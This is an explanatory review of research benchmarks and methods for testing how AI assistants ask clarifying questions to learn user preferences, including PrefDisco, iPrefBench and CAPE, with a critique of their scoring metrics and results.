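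Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their simulator deflects wrongly. They checked parts of the benchmark against human judgment, including whether a language model could correctly identify the items revealed in a reply. Agreement on the revealed items was good, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But that check covers only what the simulated user said, so it can't catch an item the user should have revealed and didn't.

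*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, a Google study by Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), offers some evidence that these errors occur. The study trained a model to find out people's taste in films. The simulated user looks for the answer in a profile written from a real person's film ratings. If the profile has no answer, the user says "I don't know", and the test program records "No Preference".

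The researchers compared two simulated users, Gemini with no special training and Gemma, a much smaller model that they had trained to find answers in profiles. Gemma left fewer questions unanswered, whichever model was asking. They conclude that Gemini sometimes missed answers that were in the profile. If so, some of its "I don't know" replies were false, and the program recorded them as indifference.

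The comparison isn't conclusive, because the trained simulator may have erred in the other direction. Its training questions all came from facts in the profiles, so every question had an answer, which could have made the simulator too ready to find one. The final score would not show this, because it increases with the overlap between the assistant's reconstructed profile and the original, even if the question did not justify the reply.

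### What a non-answer tells the assistant

Researchers also have to decide what the user should say when a question really matches nothing, because the reply affects what the assistant does next. In the Google study, "I don't know" is recorded as the person having no preference. But the profile only summarizes what someone's ratings suggest, and a person may care a great deal about film music without it appearing there.

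*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a benchmark that removes important details from existing exam and reasoning questions. The simulated user has a checklist of the missing details and reveals one only if the assistant explicitly asks for it. If the assistant asks whether a patient smokes and the case description doesn't mention it, AskBench has no fixed reply, so the language model playing the patient has to improvise. It could say that it doesn't know, but it could also say no, which the assistant would reasonably treat as a medical fact.

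Zhao and colleagues used two other language models to simulate the user in 50 conversations and found that the replies had similar statistical properties. This suggests the choice of model matters little, but three models can make up similar answers that are all wrong.

AskBench allows three turns, and the last must be an answer, so an assistant can ask at most twice. The checklist averaged 3.7 items in a sample of 50 cases, so an assistant usually has to ask about several at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, obtained every missing item in only 12.4% of conversations but gave the correct answer in 56.7%, so many of the missing details were evidently unnecessary or easy to guess.

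Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding questions that addressed checklist items, with the largest reward for a question that covered them all. The share of conversations in which the model obtained everything rose from 21.4% to 67.9%, and its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a more informative reply. In one of its tasks, the simulated user asks an ambiguous factual question with one of its possible meanings in mind. If the assistant asks something that can't be answered from that meaning, the user says, "That is irrelevant." The assistant keeps a list of guesses about what the user means and reweights them after each reply, so it can use "That is irrelevant" to rule out guesses for which its question would have mattered.

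Replying "That is irrelevant" also requires the user to know what matters to the answer. This is plausible when the assistant only needs to learn which meaning the user intended. But a man with back pain who is asked about numbness in his leg can say whether he has any and still may not know whether it matters. If the simulator wrongly gives this reply, it does more harm than "I don't know", because the assistant has good reason to drop the subject.

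## Scoring how well an assistant asks

The disclosure rule determines what the simulated user reveals in response to a question. Researchers then have to score the assistant's skill from the conversation. Asking well involves three decisions. The assistant has to notice that the request leaves something open and decide to ask, choose a question whose answer would change its response, and recognize when another question is no longer worth the person's time.

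Using the answers is a separate skill from asking good questions. An assistant can learn that the man with back pain wants plain language and still write him a page of jargon about lumbar facet joints. If a judge reads only that page, the assistant may get the same score as one that never asked.

### What each score captures

The choice of question is easiest to see when two assistants both ask questions and both eventually succeed. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a passive user who wants restaurant recommendations for Mumbai and avoids spicy food. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini asks about cuisine, then about fine or casual dining, and then about dietary restrictions, which reveals the preference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, also asks about cuisine, but then asks about regions of India, regional dishes and festivals, and reaches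 dietary restrictions only with its fifth question.

Tsaknakis and colleagues measure the success rate, which is the share of conversations in which an answer satisfies every hidden preference, and the average number of turns. Each turn, the assistant must ask one question and then write a complete answer, and the judge ends the conversation as soon as an answer satisfies every preference. The assistant therefore never decides whether to ask or when to stop. A failed conversation counts as ten turns, the maximum, so failures raise the average. When GPT-4o-mini summarized news articles for passive users, it succeeded 80% of the time and averaged 3.82 turns, or about 2.3 excluding failures.

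Since a failure in this test could come from the questions or from the answer, the researchers also sorted the errors by type. In the two most common types, the assistant learned a preference but then contradicted or neglected it during the conversation, or applied it only partially. In other cases, it left a known preference out of the answer or never brought the preference out at all. These models, which were small and are now old, had often asked the right question but mishandled the user's reply.

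A score can also leave out the final answer. In their study of film preferences, Montazeralghaem and colleagues compare the profile the assistant has assembled with the hidden one, using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how many words and phrases two texts share. The program stops after ten questions or when the profiles match, so the score reflects only the choice of questions.

Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, a test of agents that operate a phone, use two scores that also cover the decision to ask. Each task leaves out some details that the agent can infer from a record of the user's past activity and others that only the user can supply. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the record shows which restaurant they mean, but the agent has to ask about the time and the number of people. The researchers count how many of these ask-only details the agent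 obtains:

recall = ask-only details obtained ÷ ask-only details in the tasks

precision = ask-only details obtained ÷ separate requests for information

Suppose the agent asks which restaurant the user means and what time they want to eat. It obtains one of the two ask-only details, so recall is 50%. One of its two requests is unnecessary, so precision is also 50%. An agent that never asks has zero recall, and one that asks about everything has low precision.

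| Score | Deciding to ask | Choosing questions | Stopping | Using answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VagueBench: how often the model asks first | Yes | No | No | No |
| VagueBench: items recovered per question | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues: profile overlap | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tsaknakis and colleagues: success rate | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ning and colleagues: recall and precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
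| *PrefDisco*: preference alignment | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*PrefDisco* has the broadest score in the table, so its results are the hardest to attribute to any one skill. The score barely measures the assistant's decision to ask, because the prompt tells it to ask.

### The PrefDisco experiment

Li and colleagues drew problems with known answers from ten existing benchmarks. MATH-500 and AIME cover mathematics, LogiQA covers logic, and MascQA, ScienceQA and MedQA cover materials science, general science and medicine. MMLU and SimpleQA test general knowledge, while CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA test everyday and social reasoning. The researchers sampled 100 problems from each benchmark and assigned each problem ten personas from a pool of 100, which gave 10,000 scenarios in total.

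The personas are based on the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questions for personality tests. A persona's traits stayed the same throughout, but for each problem a language model selected 20 to 25 relevant attributes and rated their importance to the persona from 1 to 5. The model was prompted to spread out the ratings, because if every attribute mattered equally, every question would be equally good.

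Another prompt produced a scoring guide for each preference. This work was divided at random among GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 so that one model's tendencies would not shape the whole benchmark.

The study tested 21 models, seven each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, under three conditions. In the baseline, the model received only the problem. In discovery, it was prompted to learn about the user's background, goals and preferences before answering, with a limit of five turns. In the oracle condition, it received the full profile at the start. Comparing baseline with discovery was meant to show what a model gained by asking. The oracle condition was meant to show how well it could personalize an answer with the full profile.

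### The preference alignment score

For each preference in the profile, the judge reads the final answer and a description of what a good and a bad match would look like for that user. If someone wants simple terminology, plain language throughout earns a 5, occasional unnecessary jargon a 3 and highly technical language a 1. The preference alignment score is the weighted average of these ratings:

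alignment = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here g is the rating for one preference and w is its weight. Li and colleagues define the ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, but their instructions to the judge allow only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so an answer that ignores every preference scores 1. Bose and colleagues reuse the measure but tell the judge to give 0 for any preference the answer does not address at all, so alignment scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

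Le Thi Lan's conversation about the school party is an example of how the average works. The importance ratings of her 23 preferences add up to 92, so a preference of importance 5 has a weight of 5/92, or about 0.054, and one of importance 1 has a weight of about 0.011. The judge happened to use only the ratings 1, 3 and 5 for her three answers.

| Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer | Weight rated 5 | Weight rated 3 | Weight rated 1 | Alignment |
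|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29% | 33% | 38% | 2.82 |
| Discovery | 18% | 41% | 40% | 2.56 |
| Oracle | 53% | 47% | 0% | 4.06 |

The baseline and discovery answers offered similar solutions, and the whole difference in their scores comes from six of the 23 ratings. In the discovery answer, the ratings for depth of explanation, practical logic, hands-on engagement and support for trial and error were each two points lower. All four have the highest weight, so each drop lowered the score by about 0.11. The ratings for practical application and connection to the real world were two points higher and together added 0.17.

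Models differ in how well they answer without any information and how well they use a full profile, so the researchers also calculate a normalized score:

normalized score = 100 × (discovery − baseline) ÷ (oracle − baseline)

A score of 0 means that asking did not change alignment, 100 means that the answer matched preferences as well as one written with the full profile, and a negative score means that it matched them less well than the baseline answer. For Lan, the calculation is:

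100 × (2.56 − 2.82) ÷ (4.06 − 2.82) = −21

This is close to Haiku's published score of −19.1 for AIME as a whole, so her conversation is not unusually bad for that model and benchmark.

*Personalized Reasoning* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) defined the ratings in *PrefDisco*'s first version on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying every rating by the same constant changes the alignment score but not the normalized score, because the constant cancels out of the normalized score's fraction.

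### How much the models gained by asking

Across 21 models and ten benchmarks, the normalized score was negative in 61 of 210 combinations (29.0%). The 210 published scores average about 7, so asking questions closed only a small part of the gap between a generic answer and a fully informed one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best result, 40.3 on AIME, and OpenAI's o3 had the worst, −50.4 on LogiQA.

The table gives the number of models that scored below their baseline on each benchmark and the average of the 21 published scores.

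| Benchmark | Models below baseline | Average normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5 | 11.9 |
| SocialIQA | 4 | 10.1 |
| MascQA | 6 | 9.5 |
| MMLU | 5 | 9.4 |
| MedQA | 5 | 7.8 |
| ScienceQA | 3 | 6.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 6 | 6.3 |
| SimpleQA | 6 | 4.5 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 1.9 |
| LogiQA | 11 | 0.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that social reasoning benefits most from questions and that mathematics suffers. Their scores support this for MATH-500 but not for AIME, which has the highest average of any benchmark. The differences between models are at least as striking as those between benchmarks. Five models, including o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, stayed above their baseline on all ten benchmarks, while o3-mini fell below its baseline on nine. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the older models in the study, had the highest average of any model, about 23. These differences make it hard to attribute the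 failures to something all language models share.

In the discovery condition, models asked an average of 1.42 questions according to the paper's introduction and 1.48 according to its results section. Asking more questions correlated with better alignment, with a coefficient of 0.445, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The slope was 0.474 for Google's models, 0.379 for OpenAI's and 0.117 for Anthropic's, which the researchers take as a sign that Google's models asked more useful questions.

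The models' accuracy on the problems was 65.2% in the baseline condition, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% in the discovery condition, where they asked questions first. In the discovery condition, accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA. In one published example, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved Dmitri Volkov's number theory problem when it had no information about him, but got it wrong when personalizing the answer.

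Finally, the researchers made the models ask exactly two, four or eight questions instead of letting them decide when to stop. With more questions, alignment still got worse on MATH-500 and MascQA and still improved on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA. They conclude that the models do poorly on mathematics because they struggle to combine formal reasoning with a user's preferences, not because they stop asking too early.

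### What the 29% counts

The 29.0% is a share of combinations of a model and a benchmark, each covering 1,000 scenarios, although the abstract's phrase "naive personalization attempts" suggests individual conversations. If a model improved 600 answers by 0.1 and worsened 400 by 0.2, its average would fall by 0.02 and the combination would count as a failure, even though most of the answers had improved. A combination with a positive average could likewise include hundreds of worse answers. The share of conversations in which asking made the answer worse could therefore be well above or below 29%.

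Sixteen of the 61 failures are also very small, with normalized scores between −5 and 0, and the published scores have no margins of error. In an earlier workshop version, Li and colleagues tested 22 models on ten tasks and reported that 42.6% of the model-task combinations failed. The extra model cannot explain the difference, because even if it had failed on all ten tasks, adding it to the later results would raise the share only to 32%. Some other change to the models, the data or the scoring must have caused most of the difference.

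### Small gaps between baseline and oracle

The normalized score becomes unstable when the full profile hardly helps. Tomoko Nakamura, another *PrefDisco* persona, inspects electronics on the night shift at a factory in Osaka and wants rigorous, precise analysis. Her problem, from SocialIQA, says that Remy retook a test to see if they could do even better. The assistant has to describe Remy as "relieved", "like a winner" or "do well". Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.71 in the baseline condition, 3.24 in discovery and 3.96 with the full profile. The normalized score is therefore:

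100 × (3.24 − 3.71) ÷ (3.96 − 3.71) = −188

Tomoko's drop in alignment was less than twice Lan's, but her normalized score is about nine times as bad. If the oracle answer had scored slightly below the baseline, the normalized score would have changed sign, and the same poor discovery answer would have counted as an improvement.

How much such cases affect the results depends on the order of the calculation. Averaging 1,000 normalized scores would let a few extreme ones dominate, while averaging the alignment scores first and then normalizing would reduce their effect. The paper's description fits either method.

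The assistant did not ask Tomoko about her preferences. It asked what kind of test Remy had taken and whether Remy wanted a specific grade. The simulated user replied that it was a maths test, a detail that appears in neither the problem nor her profile. The assistant clearly failed to choose useful questions in this conversation, but the size of the normalized score is mostly due to the small gap between baseline and oracle.

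In the baseline condition, Gemini refused to pick any of the three options and suggested "determined" instead. The judge still rated the answer highly for rigour and avoiding mistakes, because the alignment score takes no account of correctness. The accuracy measure is supposed to catch this problem, but it was marked wrongly in this example. The answer key gives "like a winner", yet the published record marks "do well" as correct in both the discovery and oracle conditions. One wrongly marked example is weak evidence about 10,000 scenarios, but it is a reason for caution about accuracy differences of two or three points.

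### What the prompts ask for

Li and colleagues treat an average of about 1.4 questions as far too few when the limit is five turns. But in their discovery prompt, they instruct the model to "Start by asking one or two clarifying questions" and to avoid interrogating the user, so 1.4 is roughly what they requested. They also instruct it not to answer until it has enough information, so a model could reasonably have kept asking. The experiment cannot show whether the models would have asked more with a neutral instruction, or asked at all without one.

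The prompts also give the model different goals. The oracle prompt and the final instruction in the discovery condition both say that the model's "primary goal" is to match the user's preferences, while the baseline has no such instruction. A model told to put preferences first might take less care over the mathematics, which could explain why accuracy fell in those two conditions. The researchers argue instead that adapting to preferences makes reasoning harder, and suggest that training on problems with checkable answers has made models rigid. About two-thirds of the overall drop occurs in the oracle condition, which involves no conversation, so the extra turns are not the main cause. Separating the effect of the goal's wording from the effect of adapting to preferences would require a baseline that asks for a well-personalized answer but provides no profile.

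The same baseline would help explain the drops in alignment. After the questions, the program tells the model that it should have learned about the user's preferences and must follow them. Haiku, for instance, ended its answer to Lan by stating that it had matched her preference for a step-by-step explanation, the only preference it had found. A model may do worse because it puts too much weight on the little it has learned, even if its question was sensible.

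### Separating questions from answers

The correlation between questions and alignment does not show that asking more questions caused higher alignment. A model that asks more may also be better at using a profile, and some problems may invite both more questions and better explanations. The correlation of 0.445 also leaves about 80% of the variation in alignment unexplained. The different slopes for the three companies are also ambiguous, since a model might gain more per question by asking better questions or by making better use of ordinary replies.

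Fixing the number of questions means that models no longer decide when to stop asking, but each model still chooses its own questions and writes its own answer. A decline on MATH-500 could therefore come from asking eight useless questions or from failing to combine eight useful replies with a correct proof. To test only how well models use answers, researchers could skip the conversation and give every model the same three preferences from the profile. If alignment still fell below the baseline, poor questions could not be the cause.

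The fixed runs also provide weak support for the five-turn limit. The researchers say performance levels off at around three to five turns, but they tested only runs of two, four and eight questions, which is too few lengths to place that point precisely.

An assistant also can't realistically score 100 by asking questions alone. Five questions that each brought out one of Lan's most important preferences would cover only 27% of the total weight in her profile. Two such questions in each of the five turns would cover about half. The assistant could infer other preferences, such as that a florist might enjoy comparisons with flowers, and an ordinary answer already satisfies some. Still, a low normalized score does not by itself show that the questions were bad. Evaluators need to compare it with the score that the best possible set of questions would achieve within the same budget.

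### Newer models in iPrefBench

*PrefDisco* tests 21 models from 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues presented the study at a machine learning conference in 2026, but with the same models. *iPrefBench*, published in October 2026, tests more recent models and evaluates their questions separately from the finished task.

Ning and colleagues built 130 tasks for a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and one fictional owner, Jordan Avery. The agent receives a record of 3,051 things Jordan has done on the phone and can ask a passive user questions. Human reviewers checked that the record supported each detail the agent was supposed to infer and did not reveal the details it was supposed to ask about. For the details that required asking, they also chose values that differed from an app's default settings where possible, so that a guess was less likely to be right.

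| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Ask-only choices correct | Recall | Precision | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.26 |
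| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |

The tasks contain 0.89 ask-only requirements on average, but even Opus 5 sent only about one message for every three tasks. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, so it could usually work the apps, but it often booked the wrong time or number of people. The agents also asked unnecessary questions. Between a quarter and two-fifths of their requests brought out no new ask-only detail.

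Every agent got more ask-only choices right than its recall would suggest. Kimi K3 obtained 15.9% of the ask-only details but got 39.3% of the corresponding choices right. The two percentages are averaged slightly differently, but a gap this large suggests that some guesses and default settings happened to be right. A test that scored only the finished booking would credit the agent for those guesses and defaults.

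The researchers then added a separate phase in which the agent had to look for unresolved details and ask about them before starting. Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and its share of fully correct tasks rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. Precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. These percentages imply that it obtained 29 ask-only details with 48 requests in the original test, and 96 with 226 requests in the new one. Qwen 3.8-27B's recall rose from 21.2% to 69.0%, with a smaller drop in precision, from 70.6% to 60.9%.

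The models' weights did not change, so both could already identify most of what they needed to ask about when told to look for it. Their main weakness in the original test was deciding to ask. They also used the replies well. With the extra phase, Sonnet 5 made 82.0% of the ask-only choices correctly, close to its recall of 85.0%, and Qwen made 65.0% correctly, close to its 69.0%. This does not show that newer models have overcome the difficulties with using answers that *PrefDisco* found, because a reservation time is easier to use than a preference for gardening analogies.

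The failed attempts show the same weakness. Sometimes an agent didn't notice that it had a choice to make. When the user asked for a round trip without giving dates, one agent accepted the dates the app had already filled in. In other cases, the agent noticed that a detail was missing but guessed. Qwen often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, then decided not to. Agents asked 2.3 times as often when the user's usual option was unavailable, so a visible obstacle prompted questions more reliably than a missing detail did.

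Giving Qwen the user's history made it ask less, even about things the history did not contain. Its recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full history, while its precision improved. A system that remembers its users may therefore ask fewer unnecessary questions but also miss more necessary ones.

Sonnet 5 was the simulated user, the judge and one of the agents under test. Human checks give some reassurance about this overlap. Researchers inspected exchanges involving four of the agents and found that the simulated user gave a grounded answer without volunteering anything in 96.6% of those exchanges. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 95% of recall decisions and 94% of precision decisions.

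These results show that asking too little is still a problem for much newer models. Unlike *PrefDisco*, *iPrefBench* measures this without a prompt that suggests asking one or two questions. But *iPrefBench* hides dates, times and other task details from agents that already know a lot about the user. It does not test whether a current model that asks a stranger how they like things explained would still write a worse answer than one that asks nothing.

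## Why a user who volunteers little is a hard test

The agents in *iPrefBench* failed largely because they did not ask questions. But an assistant that uses its whole question budget can still learn very little from a passive user, because most of its questions may concern things the user does not care about. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) present CAPE, the questioning method whose passive user appeared earlier, to address this problem. They first published the method as Pep and renamed it for the version at ICML, a machine learning conference.

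### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument that a passive user is hard to question has four premises:

1. The user volunteers nothing, so the assistant learns only what it asks about.
2. Each person cares about a few of the many things that could matter.
3. The assistant can ask only a few questions.
4. A question about something the person does not care about yields almost no information.

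By definition, a passive user says nothing about matters they aren't asked about. To show how preferences vary, Bose and colleagues describe two people who ask what to do about a headache. A pregnant woman has to avoid ibuprofen, while a marathon runner with a race the next day wants it because it works fast. They use "criterion" for anything a person might have a preference about, such as medication safety, urgency, clinical detail or emotional tone. They estimate that a task like this has 20 to 30 criteria and that any one person cares about two to four of them.

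*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) points out that question budgets are small because people tire of questions, guard their privacy or cost money to survey. CAPE can ask up to five questions per conversation, the same limit as in *PrefDisco*.

An assistant learns little from asking about a criterion the user doesn't care about. Suppose a task has 15 criteria and the user cares about three of them, which makes 455 possible sets of three. If the assistant asks about one criterion and the user has no preference, 364 sets remain. If the user does care about it, only 91 remain, and the assistant also learns what they want.

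Now suppose the assistant asks about five of the 15 criteria at random. It can expect to find 5 × 3/15 = 1 of the three preferences. The chance that it finds none is

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) = 0.26

because each question in turn has to land on one of the 12 criteria that do not matter. The table also gives the chances for 25 criteria, since Bose and colleagues put the number at 20 to 30 per task in one part of their study and at about 15 in another.

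| Preferences found with five random questions | 15 criteria | 25 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 50% |
| One | 49% | 41% |
| Two | 22% | 9% |
| All three | 2% | 0.4% |

With 15 criteria, the assistant would need 13 random questions before it was more likely than not to find all three preferences.

The arithmetic also assumes that each question covers one criterion. An assistant that could ask about three at once would cover all 15 in five questions, so the difficulty depends partly on the disclosure rule. Another assumption is that the assistant can't tell which preferences are more likely. In practice, a request about a headache makes some preferences more likely than others, and one answer may hint at the next.

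The simulated users care about only a few things partly because the researchers designed the test that way. Le Thi Lan's original profile in *PrefDisco* lists 23 preferences, so almost any sensible question about how to explain the problem would have found one. For the CAPE experiments, Bose and colleagues removed criteria that appeared in at least 10% of tasks and those held by three users or fewer, which left the average user with two to four preferences. They did this to make the test harder, so the figure describes their benchmark and is not a finding about people.

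### How CAPE works

CAPE is based on the observation that preferences are correlated. Someone worried about a medicine's safety probably also wants reassurance more than clinical depth, so an answer about one can help predict the other. CAPE learns these correlations from complete profiles before it is used with a new user. It then uses each answer to update its predictions for every criterion, including those it never asks about.

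The belief model is the part that holds these predictions. Bose and colleagues tried two versions, and the simpler one sorts people into types. Their example of two opposite users shows how it works, although the numbers here are invented. Both users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. One wants a casual, engaging answer and the other wants a formal, thorough one.

Suppose the belief model has only these two types and considers them equally likely at first. In past profiles, 80% of casual people and 10% of formal people wanted a conversational tone. If the new user says they want one, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are casual:

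(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

If the user says no to a conversational tone, the probability that they are casual falls to 18%. The answer also changes predictions about things nobody has mentioned, such as humour. If 70% of casual people and 10% of formal people like humour, the model starts with a 40% chance that this user does. That chance rises to 63% if the user says yes to a conversational tone and drops to 21% if they say no.

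The same calculation can guide the choice of question. Information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the model's uncertainty about the person:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

With two equally likely types, the uncertainty about the user's type is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Asking about tone would reduce it by about 0.4 bits on average. If half of each type liked analogies, asking about analogies wouldn't reduce it at all, because either answer would fit both types equally well. A system using a simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, asks about whichever preference is hardest to predict. Here it would ask about analogies, where the chances are even, instead of tone, where they are 45 to 55. The answer would show only whether the user likes analogies.

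The version of CAPE behind the main results uses a linear regression for each criterion instead of types. Each regression predicts the user's rating, from 1 to 5, as a weighted sum of inputs that record whether the user has rated each of the other criteria and what the ratings were. Each new answer fills in two inputs and so changes the predictions. The regression is Bayesian, meaning that it tracks uncertainty about the weights, so every prediction has a variance. The information gain of a question is then the expected fall in the total variance for the other criteria. The whole model has about 10,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language models it was tested against.

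The next table shows the results for the casual and formal users in the study. Its last column gives the questions asked by a language model trained by reinforcement learning to question users, along with both users' ratings.

| Question | CAPE, casual user | CAPE, formal user | Trained model (casual, formal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversational tone: 5 | Conversational tone: 1 | Conversational tone: 5, 1 |
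| 2 | Humour: 4 | Formal definitions: 5 | Academic citations: none, none |
| 3 | Real-world examples: 5 | Structured format: 4 | Technical terminology: 1, 3 |
| 4 | Storytelling: 3 | Comprehensive coverage: 5 | Abstract principles: none, 2 |
| 5 | Analogies: none | Precise language: 3 | Theoretical framework: none, none |

CAPE and the trained model opened with the same question, since neither knew anything about the user yet. Because the formal user disliked a conversational tone, CAPE then asked about definitions and structure. By the researchers' count, CAPE found all three of each user's preferences, while the trained model found one of the casual user's and none of the formal user's.

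The users also rated things outside their three listed preferences. The formal user rated all five criteria that CAPE asked about. The passive prompt allows such answers, so the assistant sometimes learns more from a question that misses the listed preferences than the argument for difficulty assumes.

### Alignment scores

The experiments used four of the *PrefDisco* problem sets, each with 100 problems and 50 users per problem. Bose and colleagues trained CAPE on 80% of the problems and tested it on the rest. After five questions, CAPE predicted the user's complete profile, and GPT-4.1 used this prediction to write the final answer. GPT-4.1 also judged how well the answer fitted the true profile.

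The scores are shares of the oracle's improvement, calculated like the normalized score in *PrefDisco*.

| Method | Medicine (MedQA) | Mathematics (AIME) | Social reasoning (SocialIQA) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| CollabLLM | 20.3% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
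| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

The first three methods use Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. One version is simply instructed to ask informative questions. CollabLLM was trained for good general conversation. The reinforcement learning version was trained in conversations with simulated users, which strengthened whatever it had done in those that led to a well-matched final answer. The population average method asks no questions and gives GPT-4.1 the average preferences of the users in the training data.

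CAPE scored highest on every problem set, at 77% to 87%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning and 18% to 31% for prompting. But the gap between CAPE and the prompted model does not measure the quality of their questions, because the two passed different amounts of information to GPT-4.1. The prompted model was instructed to pass on only preferences supported by the conversation and to leave out anything the user was indifferent to. If it found one preference of three, GPT-4.1 received only that one. CAPE passed on a prediction for every criterion, including those it had never asked about. A fairer comparison would feed the prompted model's questions and the user's answers into CAPE's belief model and use it to predict the remaining preferences.

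Similar doubts apply to the comparison of how many questions each method needed. On social reasoning and common sense, even when the reinforcement learning model could ask 15 questions, it scored lower than CAPE did after one. If a task has about 15 criteria, as one part of the study states, a model that did not repeat itself would have asked about nearly all of them by then, so this model must have either repeated questions or been bad at turning the answers into a useful profile. CAPE also had a large head start, because its predictions build on population averages, which reach 82.1% and 72.4% on these problem sets without any questions.

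### Asking everyone the same questions

The trained model asked the casual and the formal user the same five questions, although their answers were nearly opposite. Bose and colleagues measure this tendency using pairs of users whose conversations are identical until they answer a question differently. Adaptivity is the share of these pairs in which the model then asks the two users different questions.

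| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 17.3% | 29.1% | 28.7% | 22.4% |
| CollabLLM | 28.3% | 44.3% | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.4% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 21.6% |
| CAPE | 49.2% | 39.4% | 61.8% | 43.3% |

On the AIME mathematics problems, the trained model always asked the same next question, whatever the user answered. Yet AIME was also the only problem set where it scored above the population average. A fixed list of questions can work well when many users care about the same things, and Bose and colleagues found that preferences overlapped more in mathematics and medicine than in the other two sets.

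A high adaptivity score does not show that an assistant asks good questions either. CollabLLM changed its questions more often than CAPE on two of the four problem sets, yet had the lowest alignment scores on three. It moved between general topics, such as the user's background and learning preferences, instead of following up on the user's answers. An assistant that ignored every answer and chose its second question at random from the 14 remaining criteria would score about 93% on adaptivity. CAPE's scores may also partly reflect chance, because the variants selected for AIME and SocialIQA include some randomness in the choice of question. To separate adaptation from chance, the researchers would need to know how often the next question differs when two users give the same answer.

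They also looked at one medical problem with eight users, including Piotr Nowakowski, the instrument maker. The trained model asked all eight about hands-on verification steps, then storytelling, then error prevention. The users' profiles list 16 preferences in total, including visual aids for a teacher, citations for a researcher and analogies for an artist. The three questions matched one of these preferences, error prevention for Tomoko Nakamura, the factory inspector.

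These were poor questions for this group, because nobody's profile mentions hands-on verification or storytelling. Piotr deflected both. If the other seven users did too, the model had received the same answers from everyone and had no reason to vary the third question. CAPE would also have asked them all the same thing unless it chose partly at random. Because misses reveal so little about a user, the repetition here is much weaker evidence of a fixed script than the 0% on AIME, which includes only users who answered differently.

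Bose and colleagues attribute the fixed scripts to how reinforcement learning gives feedback. The model receives one score after five questions, with no indication of which ones helped. With 20 criteria there are more than a million possible sequences of five, and they argue that training would have to explore a substantial share of them. This probably overstates the problem, because a language model can generalize from one sequence to a similar one. But a single final score still provides little information about each question, whereas a belief model trained on complete profiles receives a correct value for every criterion.

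In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure outside preference elicitation. They trained language-model agents on planning, mathematics, web navigation and other tasks, and found that the agents' written reasoning could become a template that still varied between attempts but no longer depended on the problem. They call this template collapse. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them earn similar rewards, the comparison gives little indication of which attempt to imitate. Other parts of the training objective, which are the same for every problem, then outweigh the rewards and make the reasoning more alike across problems. Training only on problems where the rewards varied most reduced the collapse.

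Passive users could well produce the same conditions. If most question sequences reveal at most one preference, the final answers will be about equally good and earn similar rewards. *RAGEN-2* does not study questions to users, so this is a guess about CAPE's competitor. It fits the better results, described earlier, of Zhang and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues, whose training methods reward each question for what it reveals. Bose and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which a model would learn to choose questions for a fixed belief model and receive a reward after each one.

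A fixed list of questions may also be a reasonable design. Wang, Wu and Zeevi describe how to choose the list in advance by repeatedly adding the question that should most reduce uncertainty across the whole population. They expect a fixed list to need more questions than an adaptive method, but note that the list may be more robust when the model of the population is wrong. An adaptive method that misinterprets the first answer can use its remaining questions on the wrong topic.

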